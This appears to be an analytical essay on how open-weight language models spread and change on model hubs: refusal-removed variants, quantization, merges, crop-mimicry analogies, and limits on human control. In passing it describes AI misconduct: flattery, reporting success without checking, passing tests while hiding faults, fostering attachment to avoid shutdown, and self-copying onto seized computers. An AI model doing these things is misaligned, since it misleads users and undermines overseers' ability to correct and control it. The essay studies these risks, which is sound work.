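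Fine-tuners and mergers choose the parents directly, but often for reasons unrelated to the trait in question. Among models altered to refuse less, the share built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the change to availability, since Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, had become widely used. The makers selected unconsciously, and their models inherited any other peculiarities of Qwen.

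According to *MERGE³* (2025), models can be merged only if they are all fine-tunes of the same base model. The 27 models in its own experiments all came from Mistral-7B. This restriction follows from how weights combine, so a model without relatives cannot be merged, however good or popular it is. The restriction also favours large families, because a family with ten fine-tunes offers 45 possible pairs of parents, while one with 1,000 offers 499,500.

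### Quantized copies and the hardware filter

Hardware is the best example of a filter, because its effect is simple to calculate. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB of memory, roughly what a mid-range home graphics card holds. A model with 32 billion weights needs 64 GB, far too much for such a card, but a 4-bit quantization of it needs about 16 GB and fits on a 24 GB card. With 70 billion weights, even the 4-bit copy needs 35 GB and does not fit.

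Model sizes cluster around these limits. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) analysed 8,608 repositories of language models apparently altered to refuse less. The most common size was 8.1 billion weights (about 1,750 models), and the most common storage size was 15.8 GB. Most downloads of mainstream models are also of small ones. Lambert and Brand found that models with 7 to 9 billion weights received 33.8% of downloads, and all models under 10 billion received about 75%. In February 2026, six small models from the Qwen3 series had as many downloads as all the models of six competing organisations combined.

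By the criterion of choice, this filter is at least partly blind. Few people want a model to be small for its own sake, and many would presumably take a larger one if it ran on their machine. Small models would keep their advantage even if users' tastes in writing style or refusals changed completely. But makers know about the hardware limit and design for it. Lambert and Brand say that 32 and 70 billion weights became standard sizes because of popular hardware. When a company trains an 8-billion-weight model so that hobbyists can run it, it is anticipating the filter, so the change is directed.

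Quantization lets people run a larger model on the same hardware, so those who make quantized copies partly decide which models others can run. 10a Labs argues that without such copies, an uncensored model is not, in practice, available to application developers on a large scale. The download figures suggest that quantized copies play a smaller role than this. Longpre and colleagues attribute only 4% of downloads on the hub to quantizations, compared with 21% to models made by ordinary fine-tuning. Sokhansanj found that quantized copies made up 47.5% of the repositories of altered models but received 10.1% of the downloads from those repositories.

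The 10.1% is probably too low. An account called mradermacher, the largest publisher of quantized uncensored models in 10a Labs' data, had 21.5% of all the downloads Sokhansanj tracked. Sokhansanj treated models without a precision label as unquantized, so many quantized copies may have been miscategorized. Even so, people evidently download many models at full precision, and some of them may then compress the models themselves.

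Selecting models by size changes their other traits only if those traits vary with size. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and found no systematic relation between their size and how often they complied with unsafe requests. The limits of home hardware explain why the typical altered model is small, but on this evidence they give no reason to expect refusals to become rarer.

### Husbandry or ecology

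Müller and colleagues argue that open-weight models have already moved some way from breeding towards an ecosystem. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that such models are cheap to copy and modify, and that many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors, shape fitness. This looks to them "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, adversaries for offensive capability and markets for speed over safety. This later selection could bring back traits the company had bred out.

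Boudry answers that many people with different tastes can still act as breeders. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from countless decisions, often unconscious, by thousands of people without a central programme. He also thinks that because the people choosing vary, AI is less likely to converge on one type, selfish or otherwise, just as people have bred dogs in many directions. If someone selects a model for its usefulness in attacks, he attributes the harm to that person's intentions, and he compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. In their July 2026 reply to him, Müller and colleagues discussed testing, deception and self-replication but did not return to the point about many breeders.

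Boudry is right that selection on a hub is not blind. Traits can spread because people want them, however many people are choosing. If all the hobbyists on a hub came to prefer strict models, strict models would multiply. A similar change in preferences would not help slow antelopes survive in the wild.

But the phrase about ecology may be more about oversight than choice. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) stresses the lack of top-down oversight in the ecosystem scenario. The abstract of Boudry and Friederich's paper, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, also mentions top-down direction alongside intelligent agency. An open hub has plenty of intelligent agency but very little top-down direction. A kennel owner who dislikes how the dogs are turning out can stop breeding them, whereas nobody can stop people from making new versions of a popular open-weight model.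 After 10a Labs had collected its data, the profile and models of one account with 936 quantized copies of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs notes that versions of such models persist on other accounts and sites.

Diverse tastes prevent convergence only on the traits about which those tastes differ. Dogs vary greatly in size and coat, about which breeders disagreed, but they are much more alike in tolerating people, because hardly anyone wanted a dog that did not. On a hub, makers want models for storytelling, coding and medical questions, so their models will diverge in those abilities. But if nearly all makers have the same mild preference about some other trait, or none of them pays attention to it, their different main interests will not stop the models from converging on it.

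### How small preferences add up

A calculation shows how far a few people's preference can spread. Suppose a hub has two kinds of model, one that refuses 90% of harmful requests and one that refuses 10%, and each generation has 100 makers.

- Ten makers want fewer refusals and always build on a low-refusing model.
- One maker wants more refusals and always builds on a high-refusing model.
- The other 89 do not care about refusals and copy whatever is popular, so they divide between the two kinds in proportion to their current shares.

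If every derivative keeps its parent's rate, and x is the share of low-refusing models in one generation, the share in the next is

x′ = 0.10 + 0.89x

The share of low-refusing models rises from one half to 54.5% after one generation and about 78% after ten, then levels off at 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%. The average refusal rate falls from 50% to about 17%, even though 90 of the 100 makers never tried to lower it. The indifferent majority copies what is popular, so it passes on the effects of earlier choices rather than diluting the minority's preference.

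Many separate choices can therefore produce an outcome that most of the choosers did not intend. This is still breeding, because the direction depends on what the other 11 makers want. If ten of them wanted more refusals and one wanted fewer, low-refusing models would settle at 9%.

The calculation leaves out the companies that keep releasing new base models. If 50 of the indifferent makers always start from the latest official release, which refuses 90% of harmful requests, only 39 makers still copy what is popular, and the equation becomes x′ = 0.10 + 0.39x. The share of low-refusing models then settles at about 16%, and the average refusal rate at about 77%. The minority's preference doesn't accumulate because many makers keep returning to official releases. Real hubs seem closer to this case, since many users take the official version and new families quickly replace old ones. This protection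 lasts only as long as companies keep publishing open-weight models that refuse harmful requests.

The best evidence for a pressure that no chooser intends comes from traits that hardly anyone thinks about, such as the drift of fine-tunes towards English. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers are responding to a large market for English-language products. A maker who trains a model on English customer emails wants a good email assistant and probably has no opinion on how many languages the hub supports. When thousands of makers do the same, the typical derivative becomes less multilingual. Because the change happens between parent and derivative, its mechanism is directed change, even though nobody directed the overall trend.

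Model cards also tend to get shorter from parent to derivative, and more of them consist of automatically generated text. This saves each maker a little time but leaves everyone with less information for choosing a model, which probably makes people rely more on defaults and popularity. In the calculation, some makers who would have chosen for themselves join those who copy. The hub's breeders could therefore become less discerning over time without intending to.

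### Models altered to refuse less

Refusal is a better test, because people care about it and three studies have counted uncensored models. Two are by Sokhansanj and 10a Labs. The third, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), used the recorded links between models and training datasets to search for uncensored models on Hugging Face. The counts cover different periods and have different weaknesses.

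| Study | Models counted | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Published August 2025 | Includes base models that never had safety training |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Up to 9 September 2025 | Search terms such as "roleplay" may catch unaltered models |
| 10a Labs | 12,182 | January 2024 to early March 2026 | A language model sorted the results, with no human check |

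The total from 10a Labs consists of 3,471 originals, 8,164 quantized copies and 547 merges. All three studies count repositories, not distinct models.

The labels correspond to a difference in behaviour. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered models with 19.2%. The sample was small, and one of the unaltered models complied with 39%, but the gap is large enough to treat the altered models as carriers of the trait.

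Uncensored models are still a small part of the population. Sokhansanj's 8,608 models were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million then on the hub. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one mainstream model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lin and colleagues report that 25 uncensored models had over a million downloads each, but their leading example, with over 19 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified base model. Use through online services appears to be even rarer. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

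Uploads of altered models are rising, and 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. The hub grew by somewhat under 90,000 models a month between September 2025 and October 2026, so altered models were probably about 1% of new ones. Their share among language models must be higher, because the hub's total also includes other kinds, such as image and speech models. Even so, these figures suggest that altered models are a growing niche and that the trait is not taking over.

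### Did the trait spread because people wanted it?

The 3,471 originals are the easiest to explain. By 10a Labs' definition, somebody intentionally removed the refusals from each one. This is directed change, because it depended on what the makers wanted.

The number of uploads is a poor measure of how much people want a trait, because it also depends on how easy the models are to make. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025. Then a tool appeared that automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. The desire for fewer refusals probably already existed and became easier to act on, since it is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in the same month. New applications using such models had started to increase in mid-2025, months before the tool came out.

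Selection, unlike directed change, begins when other people decide which altered models to copy. 10a Labs has unusually good evidence on this, because three accounts made 52% of the quantized copies and each picks models in its own way.

The largest account, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies, or 36%. It takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Because its choices follow those requests, this is unconscious selection by a crowd. Users may request a model because it refuses little or because it writes well, and the totals do not distinguish between these reasons. The second account made 936 copies (11%) and deliberately selected for low refusal by picking models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third made 364 (4%) while converting more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Low refusal was incidental to its choices, and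 it would have copied strict models just as readily.

Each original has on average 2.4 quantized copies. 10a Labs gives no matching figure for fine-tunes that kept their refusals, so we can't tell from this average whether refusing less makes a model fitter, in the sense of being copied more. The number of copies also differs greatly between makers. The 192 originals from one prolific account have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals have fewer than two each. All of them had their refusals removed, so that trait can't explain the difference, but the maker's reputation or choice of base models might.

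The evidence only partly shows what people want the models for. Of the 1,643 applications, 37% were general chatbots. 10a Labs classified 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious in design and the rest as ambiguous. WYSU found only anecdotes about individual use, such as posts by several people on X who said they had generated pornography. Whatever the purpose, the developers of these applications picked models known for rarely refusing requests, and 10a Labs regards the removal of safety limits as deliberate even in the ambiguous cases.

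Most of the evidence therefore points to breeding. Makers removed refusals on purpose, at least one large account selected for the result, and developers sought it out. If all these people had wanted strict models, few altered ones would exist. Boudry's description fits this case well, including the part about breeders with bad aims. Convenience and hardware influenced which altered models did best, but there is no sign that they created the demand.

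The same counts would miss unintended changes. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023, in a paper that 10a Labs cites, that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety training even when the user does not intend it. Someone who trains a model on medical notes may weaken its refusals without noticing, and the model card will not mention it. If this happens often, choices about medicine, coding or prose could reduce refusals across thousands of ordinary derivatives without anyone intending it. Searches for models labelled "uncensored" cannot detect this. Detecting it would require taking a random sample of models fine-tuned for purposes unrelated to refusals and comparing each one's refusal rate with its parent's.

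## Looking for traits that spread at users' expense

Models that refuse less have spread on the hub mostly because people wanted them. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them, and a bad trait that nobody wants can still spread if it is hard to notice. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on such traits. Whether they would make AI "selfish" depends on which of the word's two meanings is used.

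### Selfish files and selfish agents

Biologists who call a gene selfish are using a metaphor that Richard Dawkins popularized. An animal lives for one generation, but copies of its DNA can persist for thousands, so it is useful to ask how a gene's effects helped it get copied. Boudry and Friederich point out that selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. For example, a social insect may die defending its nest, protecting relatives that carry many of the same genes. In the everyday sense, a selfish agent puts its own interests before those of others.

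A model file is selfish in the sense that a gene is if its traits get it copied. The running model need not put itself before its users, because the trait that gets it copied may be helpfulness. It also need not have goals of its own, and Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have none. Animals have a drive to keep themselves going because natural selection eliminated those that failed to, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users' prompts. If he is right, the hub contains no selfish agents, but it may still contain files that spread in ways that harm people.

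Müller and colleagues raise that possibility in a passage that Boudry quotes, asking "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound. Boudry replies, much as he and Friederich argued about cocker spaniels, that this is like saying poodles' genes manipulate people's innate liking for cute things. If AI manipulates people only in this sense, he writes, it merely extends familiar worries about addiction and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend).

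Boudry is right that neither a beet nor a poodle is a selfish agent, but the beet can do people more harm. A poodle's fluffy coat needs some grooming, while cheap sugar contributes to obesity. Hendrycks notes that evolution left people with a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which is harmful where food is plentiful. Heylighen's account of taste helps explain this. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, so taste weeds out a bad choice that natural selection would otherwise weed out by killing the animal. This works only while taste reliably indicates what is safe, and breeding crops for taste can make it less reliable.

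Such harm does not require intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. A search of a model hub should therefore look for traits that get a model copied while leaving its users worse off, whether or not the model has goals.

Boudry and Friederich find it useful to treat ideas as selfish when people copy them mindlessly, as with superstitions and fads, and less useful when people reflect on what they pass on. Many makers on a hub build on the default or most popular model without comparing it with others. Asking how a trait promotes its own copying may help explain those choices, though it adds little when a maker removes refusals on purpose.

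### Weeds that look like the crop

People can also breed a trait they are trying to eliminate. A farmer who weeds by hand pulls up the plants that look least like the crop. The weeds that look most like it survive and set seed, so over many generations the weed comes to resemble the crop. Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry after the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov. It may be the only kind of mimicry in which humans are the predator, according to *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*.

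Barnyard grass in rice paddies is a well-documented case. It usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but one form grows upright and has green stems, like rice. Researchers in China and the United States compared the genomes of the two forms and found signs of selection in regions with genes that affect the plant's shape. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports their estimate that the mimic appeared about 1,000 years ago around the Yangtze River. The human population was growing quickly at the time and a new rice variety allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively.

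Ordinary barnyard grass is also a major weed in the United States, but the mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the country's main rice region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines instead of weeding by hand. If so, the mimic spread in Asia because farmers weeding by hand mistook it for rice, though it may also have had fewer chances to establish itself in America.

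Rye turned out better for the farmers. The Scientist's *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry* explains Vavilov's proposal that the ancestors of rye and oats were weeds that came to resemble wheat. *Sequencing of historical plastid genomes reveal exceptional genetic diversity* reports ample evidence that rye descends from weedy rye. The domesticated form first appears in the seventh millennium BC, mixed into stores of two early wheats in Anatolia and Syria. Rye needed more than resemblance to become a crop. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* describes Vavilov's view that people began to cultivate rye and oats where these weeds outcompeted wheat and barley. Rye tolerates frost and poor soil, so in such places it was worth growing for itself.

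Mimicry is therefore harmful only if the mimic is worth less than what it resembles. Barnyard grass also shows a limit of the criterion of choice. The mimic spread because people weeded, and the pressure would have stopped if they had stopped, so this is selection by people. Yet it produced a weed that was harder to remove, the opposite of what they wanted.

Makers on a hub delete versions that fail their tests, and users drop models that make obvious mistakes. Suppose a hub has 1,000 models, of which 900 are sound, 90 have an obvious fault and 10 have a hidden one. In each generation, testing removes 90% of the models with the obvious fault and 10% of those with the hidden fault, and every survivor leaves one derivative like itself. After two generations, about one model has the obvious fault and eight have the hidden one. Testing has cut the number of faulty models from 100 to nine, but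 the hidden fault now accounts for about nine in ten of them, up from one in ten.

In this example the hidden fault still becomes slightly rarer. To spread, it needs an advantage that outweighs the losses from testing. Weeds gain an advantage by using water and nutrients meant for the crop. A coding model that reports success without checking its work might gain one if it seemed faster than its rivals. Suppose each surviving model with the hidden fault leaves 1.2 derivatives while a sound model leaves one. Since 90% survive testing, their number grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per generation. Models with the obvious fault, which testing catches 90% of the time, would still decline with the same advantage, because 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. For that fault to spread, each survivor would have to leave more than ten times as many derivatives as a sound model.

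### When ability and control are linked

Selection for one trait can also change another that is linked to it. Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with farm animals for this reason. They argue that an animal's coat colour doesn't affect whether people can control it, but an AI system's intelligence may. Selecting for intelligence, they write, means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

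How much this matters depends on the strength and direction of the link between the traits. Suppose related models that score 10 points higher on coding obey an instruction to stop 2 percentage points less often, and their derivatives inherit both differences. Selection that raises coding scores by 30 points would then lower obedience by about 6 percentage points, even though nobody selected for disobedience. Obedience would stay the same if the two traits were unrelated, and would rise if models that code better also followed instructions better.

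Boudry argues that a desire for dominance does not come with ability, and gives the example of chess computers, which became stronger without becoming harder to control. He says someone would have to program such a desire, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example supports his point that ability and motive are different. But two traits can be linked only if both vary, and chess programs hardly vary in how controllable they are, since they can only choose moves. People can also lose control of a system that has no wish to escape. For example, if a model writes code faster than anyone can check it, its users have less control over the result.

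In their July 2026 rejoinder, Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes it riskier to judge AI systems by outward behaviour alone. Boudry is right that breeders have nearly always judged by outward traits, but so did the rice farmers. This works well when a fault is easy to see, as with a dog that bites, but badly when good and bad individuals look alike. More capable models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

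Hubs offer only indirect evidence about the link between ability and controllability. Makers can remove most of a model's refusals while preserving nearly all of its knowledge, so those two traits can be separated. But refusal is not the same as controllability, and a model that never refuses is in one sense very obedient. A better study would take many fine-tunes of the same parent and measure their ability, how reliably they stop when told to, and whether they stay within their permissions. If the study found that more able models were harder to control, makers could select for both ability and controllability, as animal breeders do with multiple traits.

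### Holding value constant

A trait may be popular because it is useful, or because useful models happen to have it. To count as evidence for Hendrycks's worry, it must make a model more widely adopted than others that serve their users' purposes equally well. Researchers have to measure how well a model serves users by something other than popularity, such as whether its code works or whether users still think its advice was good a month later. Otherwise every popular trait would count as useful by definition.

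Suppose a study compares 100 models that flatter their users with 100 that do not. The flattering models have 12 derivatives on average and the others have 8, so flattery seems to help. But the study also finds that the flattering models are more often useful:

| | Flattering models | Average derivatives | Plain models | Average derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 75 | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| Less useful | 25 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
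| All | 100 | 12 | 100 | 8 |

Among equally useful models, flattery makes no difference to the number of derivatives, so it fails the test. It would pass if the flattering models had, say, three more derivatives than the plain ones in both rows. A matched-sibling comparison could supply suitable pairs if the siblings are equally useful.

A trait that passes the test gains more adoption than its usefulness explains. It also harms users if it makes models less useful. Suppose flattery by itself brings a model three extra derivatives, but also makes it agree with its users' mistakes, which lowers its accuracy by 5 points. If each point of accuracy adds 0.4 derivatives, the model loses two but still has a net gain of one, so flattery spreads while users get worse answers. If users are better at noticing errors, so that each point adds 0.8 derivatives, the model loses four, for a net loss of one,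 and flattery declines.

Cowen's expectation that AI will evolve to please its users is compatible with either result. Users enjoy the flattery in both cases, and the result depends on how well they can recognise the harm it does them.

### Flattery

Of the candidate traits, the two sides come closest to agreeing on flattery. Hendrycks expects training to produce it because people reward answers that match their own beliefs. Boudry says companies, regulators and consumers push strongly for AI systems to be obedient and helpful, even to the point of annoying sycophancy. Both trace flattery to what people reward, but Boudry sees it as a result of domestication, not a sign of selfishness.

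The best-known case comes from a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The episode suggests that immediate ratings can push a model towards flattery, and that a breeder can reverse the change when the fault is obvious. The update was available too briefly to show whether flattery wins users in the long run. A milder form might have attracted less attention and stayed.

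There is much less evidence from hubs. The large lineage studies measured metadata such as licences and tasks, and the counts of uncensored models dealt with refusals, so neither shows whether flattering models have more derivatives. Flattery may also matter less on a hub than in a chatbot, because someone who picks a parent model for its size or benchmark score may hardly talk to it before fine-tuning it. In that case, flattery could spread only through other users' likes and recommendations.

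A test would have to separate praise from false agreement, because a model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects is less useful for that reason alone. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same parent model to give the same answers, except that one also compliments the user. If the complimentary version attracted more derivatives, flattery would pass the constant-value test. Researchers could then measure false agreement separately to estimate the harm.

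### Emotional attachment

Hendrycks suggested in 2023 that an AI could improve its chances of survival by making people depend on it for their wellbeing, so that switching it off would have drastic consequences. He also expected some systems to become deeply involved in users' personal lives, or to take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion.

Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users campaigned to get the old model back, and some compared its removal to losing a friend. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers, and it remained available until February 2026. Users' attachment probably helped keep the model in service for about six more months, which didn't require the model to want to survive.

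The campaign is weaker evidence that attachment spreads at users' expense. Some people preferred GPT-4o's writing or found it more helpful, and companionship may itself be valuable to a lonely person. The campaign also shows how strongly some users felt, but not how many felt that way. GPT-4o stayed in service but did not reproduce, at least in the sense that matters on a hub, because OpenAI kept its weights private and users who loved it could not make derivatives.

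Attachment would work differently with open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it can survive without devoted users. Devotion could still lead to more copies if users asked for a quantization of a favourite companion, or trained a newer model on old conversations to recreate its personality. The new model would inherit the personality through the training data, and the family tree might show no link. But attachment could also reduce copying, because users content with one model have little reason to look for another.

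Hub records do not show which of these effects is larger. Searches for uncensored models have used terms such as "roleplay", but a role-play label only indicates a model's purpose, not whether anyone depends on it. A proper test would compare companion models that are equally good for their users, as measured for example by surveys of mood and loneliness over several months, and check whether those people find hardest to give up have more derivatives. This would be difficult because people who are attached to a model may also give more favorable reports of how it affects them.

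### High scores without matching usefulness

Benchmarks can mislead the people who choose models even if the models never flatter anyone. Heylighen describes the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. Teachers judged by exam results may teach to the test, and scientists judged by how many papers they publish may publish fragments instead of a complete account. Likewise, training a model on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise its score without making it much more useful.

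Hubs offer more evidence on this candidate than on the other two, but it is inconclusive. Lambert and Brand think that small leads in performance can become large leads in adoption. Merges are also far more common on the Open LLM Leaderboard than on the hub as a whole, which would make sense if makers build them to climb the ranking, though they may simply be good models. But Kahana and colleagues found models that outperformed every popular relative and still had few downloads, so a high score does little to spread a model that nobody has heard of.

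Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is driving companies to align their commercial models better, since newer models score higher on alignment tests. Boudry adds that laboratories retrain models that appear to behave deceptively, which he regards as domestication working as it should. Both may be right, but crop mimicry would produce similar results. If developers retrain whatever fails a test, scores will rise whether the bad behaviour has gone or has only stopped showing up in the test. Tests that played no part in training or selection would help to distinguish these two cases.

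The constant-value test is fairly easy to apply here because researchers can measure both benchmark scores and usefulness without asking people how they feel. They could give many sibling models a fresh set of practical tasks and look for pairs that do equally well on them but differ on a public benchmark. For example, both siblings might complete 60% of the new tasks, while one scores 85 on the benchmark and the other 70. If the higher scorers reliably gained more derivatives, inflated scores would be spreading without any benefit to users. Users would be harmed when they chose a higher-scoring model over a better one, so the study should also count how often a sibling that did worse on the new tasks, but better on the benchmark, became the more popular parent.

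## Does it matter that models do not copy themselves?

Flattery or an inflated benchmark score can spread on a hub only if people, or software working for them, copy the models that have it. A model does not copy itself, and its file stays on a server until someone downloads it, changes it and uploads the result. One might therefore object that a hub model cannot be a Darwinian individual, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's term for anything that takes part in evolution by natural selection. If so, a model's "offspring" and "fitness" are only figures of speech, and measuring them does not test Hendrycks's argument.

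### Reproducing with borrowed machinery

Many things that evolve cannot copy themselves. In *Individuals*, a chapter of a philosophy of biology textbook, Godfrey-Smith calls a cell a simple reproducer because it contains the machinery it needs to divide. Animals and bee colonies are collective reproducers because they consist of smaller things that also reproduce. Viruses and genes are scaffolded reproducers, which rely on machinery outside themselves. A virus enters a cell and causes it to copy the virus's genetic material and make protein coats for new virus particles. A gene multiplies only because cells copy their DNA.

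Viruses rely on their hosts' cells to copy them, yet they still evolve, often in ways that harm people. Godfrey-Smith's test for whether selection can act on a kind of thing amounts to Lewontin's three conditions, and he applies it to artifacts and ideas as well as animals. The test does not require things to have their own copying machinery. However, the evolution of things that pass it may still be trivial.

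A related doubt is that a model copied to another computer receives none of the original's matter, only the same pattern of bits. A seed or an egg starts as a piece of its parent, and the philosopher James Griesemer makes this material overlap part of his definition of reproduction. Godfrey-Smith answers with retroviruses such as HIV. The infected cell copies the virus's genetic sequence into its own DNA and later builds new viruses from that sequence, so a new virus contains no part of the old one, except through accidental recycling. HIV clearly evolves, so evolution does not require parents to contribute matter. Godfrey-Smith grants that this kind of reproduction depends on other things that reproduce in the ordinary way. Models likewise depend on people and computers.

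In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that outside structures can supply heredity as well as copying, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond in which single bacteria settle on reeds, and each grows into a mat at the water's surface, anchored to its reed. Each mat eventually becomes too heavy and collapses. A cell from a surviving mat drifts to the empty reed and starts a new mat, which resembles the one it came from. The bacteria cannot reproduce as mats, but because the reeds keep the mats apart and the gaps get refilled, longer-lasting mats leave more descendants.

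Rainey also reports an experiment with two types of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of these communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over after 35 rounds, but mixed communities survived when the researchers picked those closest to an equal mixture.

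The communities could not reproduce by themselves, yet selection among them had a clear effect. The comparison also separates copying from choosing, because the researchers moved the samples by hand in both versions but their preference affected the result in only one. In the other, green cells spread without anyone favouring them, because cells kept dividing inside the wells between transfers. People can therefore do all the copying at one level while something else multiplies by itself at another. Model files do not multiply between people's decisions as the green cells did, although software that copies them automatically could have a similar effect.

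Rainey's example of scaffolded AI is a personal device. Devices do not reproduce, but a law could require parents to copy the contents of their devices to a new device for each child. Each person-device pair would then have descendants, and selection could act on the pairs. A model hub provides a looser scaffold. It stores a parent model's weights, lets anyone copy them, and makes it cheaper to alter an existing model than to train a new one, so derivatives resemble their parents.

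Rainey is more doubtful about the language models that companies run for the public. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes them as systems that change over time through retraining and updates but do not reproduce independently. This fits a chatbot whose company replaces its model with a newer version. Godfrey-Smith points out that if each parent can have only one successor, some can do better than others only if the population shrinks. On a hub, however, one model may have 500 derivatives and another none. Open-weight models are therefore better candidates for Darwinian individuals than private ones, even though neither kind copies itself.

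### What a person can refuse

Something can evolve without copying itself, but the objection does identify a real difference between a model and a virus. A person can refuse to build on a model the day after reading a warning about it, even for a reason that nobody had thought of a week earlier. A cell cannot make this kind of judgement about a virus. It may have defences, such as the enzymes with which many bacteria cut up foreign DNA, but these recognise particular chemical features and took many generations to evolve. A virus that gets past them can use the cell's machinery however much harm it does.

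Rainey's examples reflect this difference. In the reed example, nothing sets a standard for what a mat should be like. But when he imagines a state that splits successful human groups in two and lets them replace the failures, he says the groups would evolve by *artificial* selection (his emphasis). A scaffold can supply reproduction in both cases, but people who run one can also decide its purpose.

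The power to refuse has limits. People usually accept or reject whole models, so a maker who doesn't know that a storytelling model flatters its users is hardly more able than the cell to stop the flattery from spreading. One maker's refusal also doesn't bind the others. Suppose 1,000 makers independently consider a dangerous model and each has a 99% chance of declining to build on it. On average, ten will still build on it, and the chance that all 1,000 decline is only about one in 23,000. This is still breeding, because those ten chose the model, but the makers on a hub cannot refuse as a group the way a kennel owner can.

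People could also find it harder to refuse to copy a model. In his 2026 paper, Rainey imagines companies that store their routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff around it, so the new company would resemble the old one. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the AI's routines. Employees could still refuse to make the next copy, but those inclined to refuse might no longer work there. Rainey calls the analysis speculative. Hendrycks describes managers who gradually give up their checks, and Rainey adds selection among companies that reproduce.

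### Crops that need growers

Crops show that a population can evolve for a long time while depending on people to reproduce. Maize kernels stay attached to the cob inside a husk, so the plant can hardly spread without a farmer. The bananas in most shops have no working seeds, and growers multiply the plants from offshoots.

Pinot meunier, a grape that many champagne houses use, depends on growers in a subtler way. Godfrey-Smith explains that the growing tip of a vine has three layers of cells. A mutation in one layer makes Pinot meunier smaller than its close relative Pinot noir, with different leaves and grapes that ripen earlier. Pollen and ovules come from another layer, so seeds would not pass on the mutation, but a cutting does because it includes all three layers. The variety has lasted for hundreds of years because growers kept taking cuttings.

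None of this stopped the plants from varying, inheriting traits or leaving different numbers of descendants, but it did let growers control which plants reproduced. Most hub models are in much the same position, though they are harder to get rid of. Maize would soon disappear from farmers' fields if they stopped sowing it, whereas a model that nobody copies can remain on servers and private disks for years, and anyone who finds it can start the lineage again.

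Crops also complicate Rainey's prediction that scaffolded things will eventually stop needing the scaffold. In the pond, a mat that reproduces more reliably leaves more descendants, so selection should favour changes that make it less dependent on the reeds. In mathematical models of mixed communities like the red and green ones, offspring kept resembling their parents even after the outside structure was gone. Maize instead became more dependent on farmers, because they sowed seed from the harvest, and plants that had already dropped their seed contributed less to that harvest.

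Selection reduces models' dependence on people only if models that copy themselves leave more descendants. Self-copying probably adds few descendants on a hub, where people already upload tens of thousands of models a month. But people choose models for their ability to write code and operate computers, and self-copying would require the same skills. A model could therefore acquire the ability to copy itself as a by-product, without any selection for using it.

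### Degrees of autonomy

Self-copying is not all or nothing. A model can depend on human decisions to four different degrees:

- A person copies it. Someone picks a parent, makes a derivative and uploads it, and can decline for any reason.
- A script copies it by rule. For example, someone writes a program that quantizes every new model with more than 1,000 downloads. The owner can change the rule or switch the program off, but does not look at each model.
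- An agent chooses what to copy. A person asks an AI agent for a better model for some purpose, and the agent picks the parent and decides how to change it.
- A system obtains its own computing resources. It pays for computers or breaks into them and runs copies of itself there, so no owner has to approve a copy or keep it running.

A script is more like a cell than a person is, because it copies whatever fits its rule. Under the 1,000-download rule, a model could gain a derivative because an automated test downloaded its files every night, even if nobody liked it. If a script searched names instead, a model could gain a derivative because its name contained the right word. The script's owner might notice and correct the rule, but until then the model's success would depend on a feature that nobody had valued.

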